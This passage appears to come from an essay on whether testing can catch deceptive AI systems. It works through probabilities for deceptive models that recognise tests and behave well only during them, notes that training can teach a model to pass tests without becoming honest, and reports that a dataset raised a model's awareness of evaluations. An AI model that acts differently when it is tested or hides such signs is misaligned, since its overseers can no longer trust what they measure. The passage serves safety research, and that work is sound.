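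Mark Xu replied that the kinds of deception people can detect give evidence about the rest, and that this evidence can also help guide training. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the tests fail independently. Suppose that one AI system in ten is deceptive, that each test catches a deceptive system 30% of the time, and that honest systems always pass. If the tests are independent, a system that passes ten of them has only about a 0.3% chance of being deceptive. But if half of the deceptive systems recognise every test and behave well during it, the chance is about 5.4%, and further tests could not bring it below about 5.3%.

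Training can make this worse. If developers use a test to correct a model, the model may learn to pass that test without becoming honest, and passing is then weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers can keep some tests out of training and look for signs inside the model that it has recognised a test. Leike reports that Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising evaluations. After Anthropic removed it, the model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. This supports Xu, since the researchers learned something useful about a property they could not verify outright. It would satisfy Wentworth only if they could also rule out that the model was hiding those signs. A 5% risk that would be tolerable in a refrigerator could also be far too high for a system that people cannot switch off or replace.
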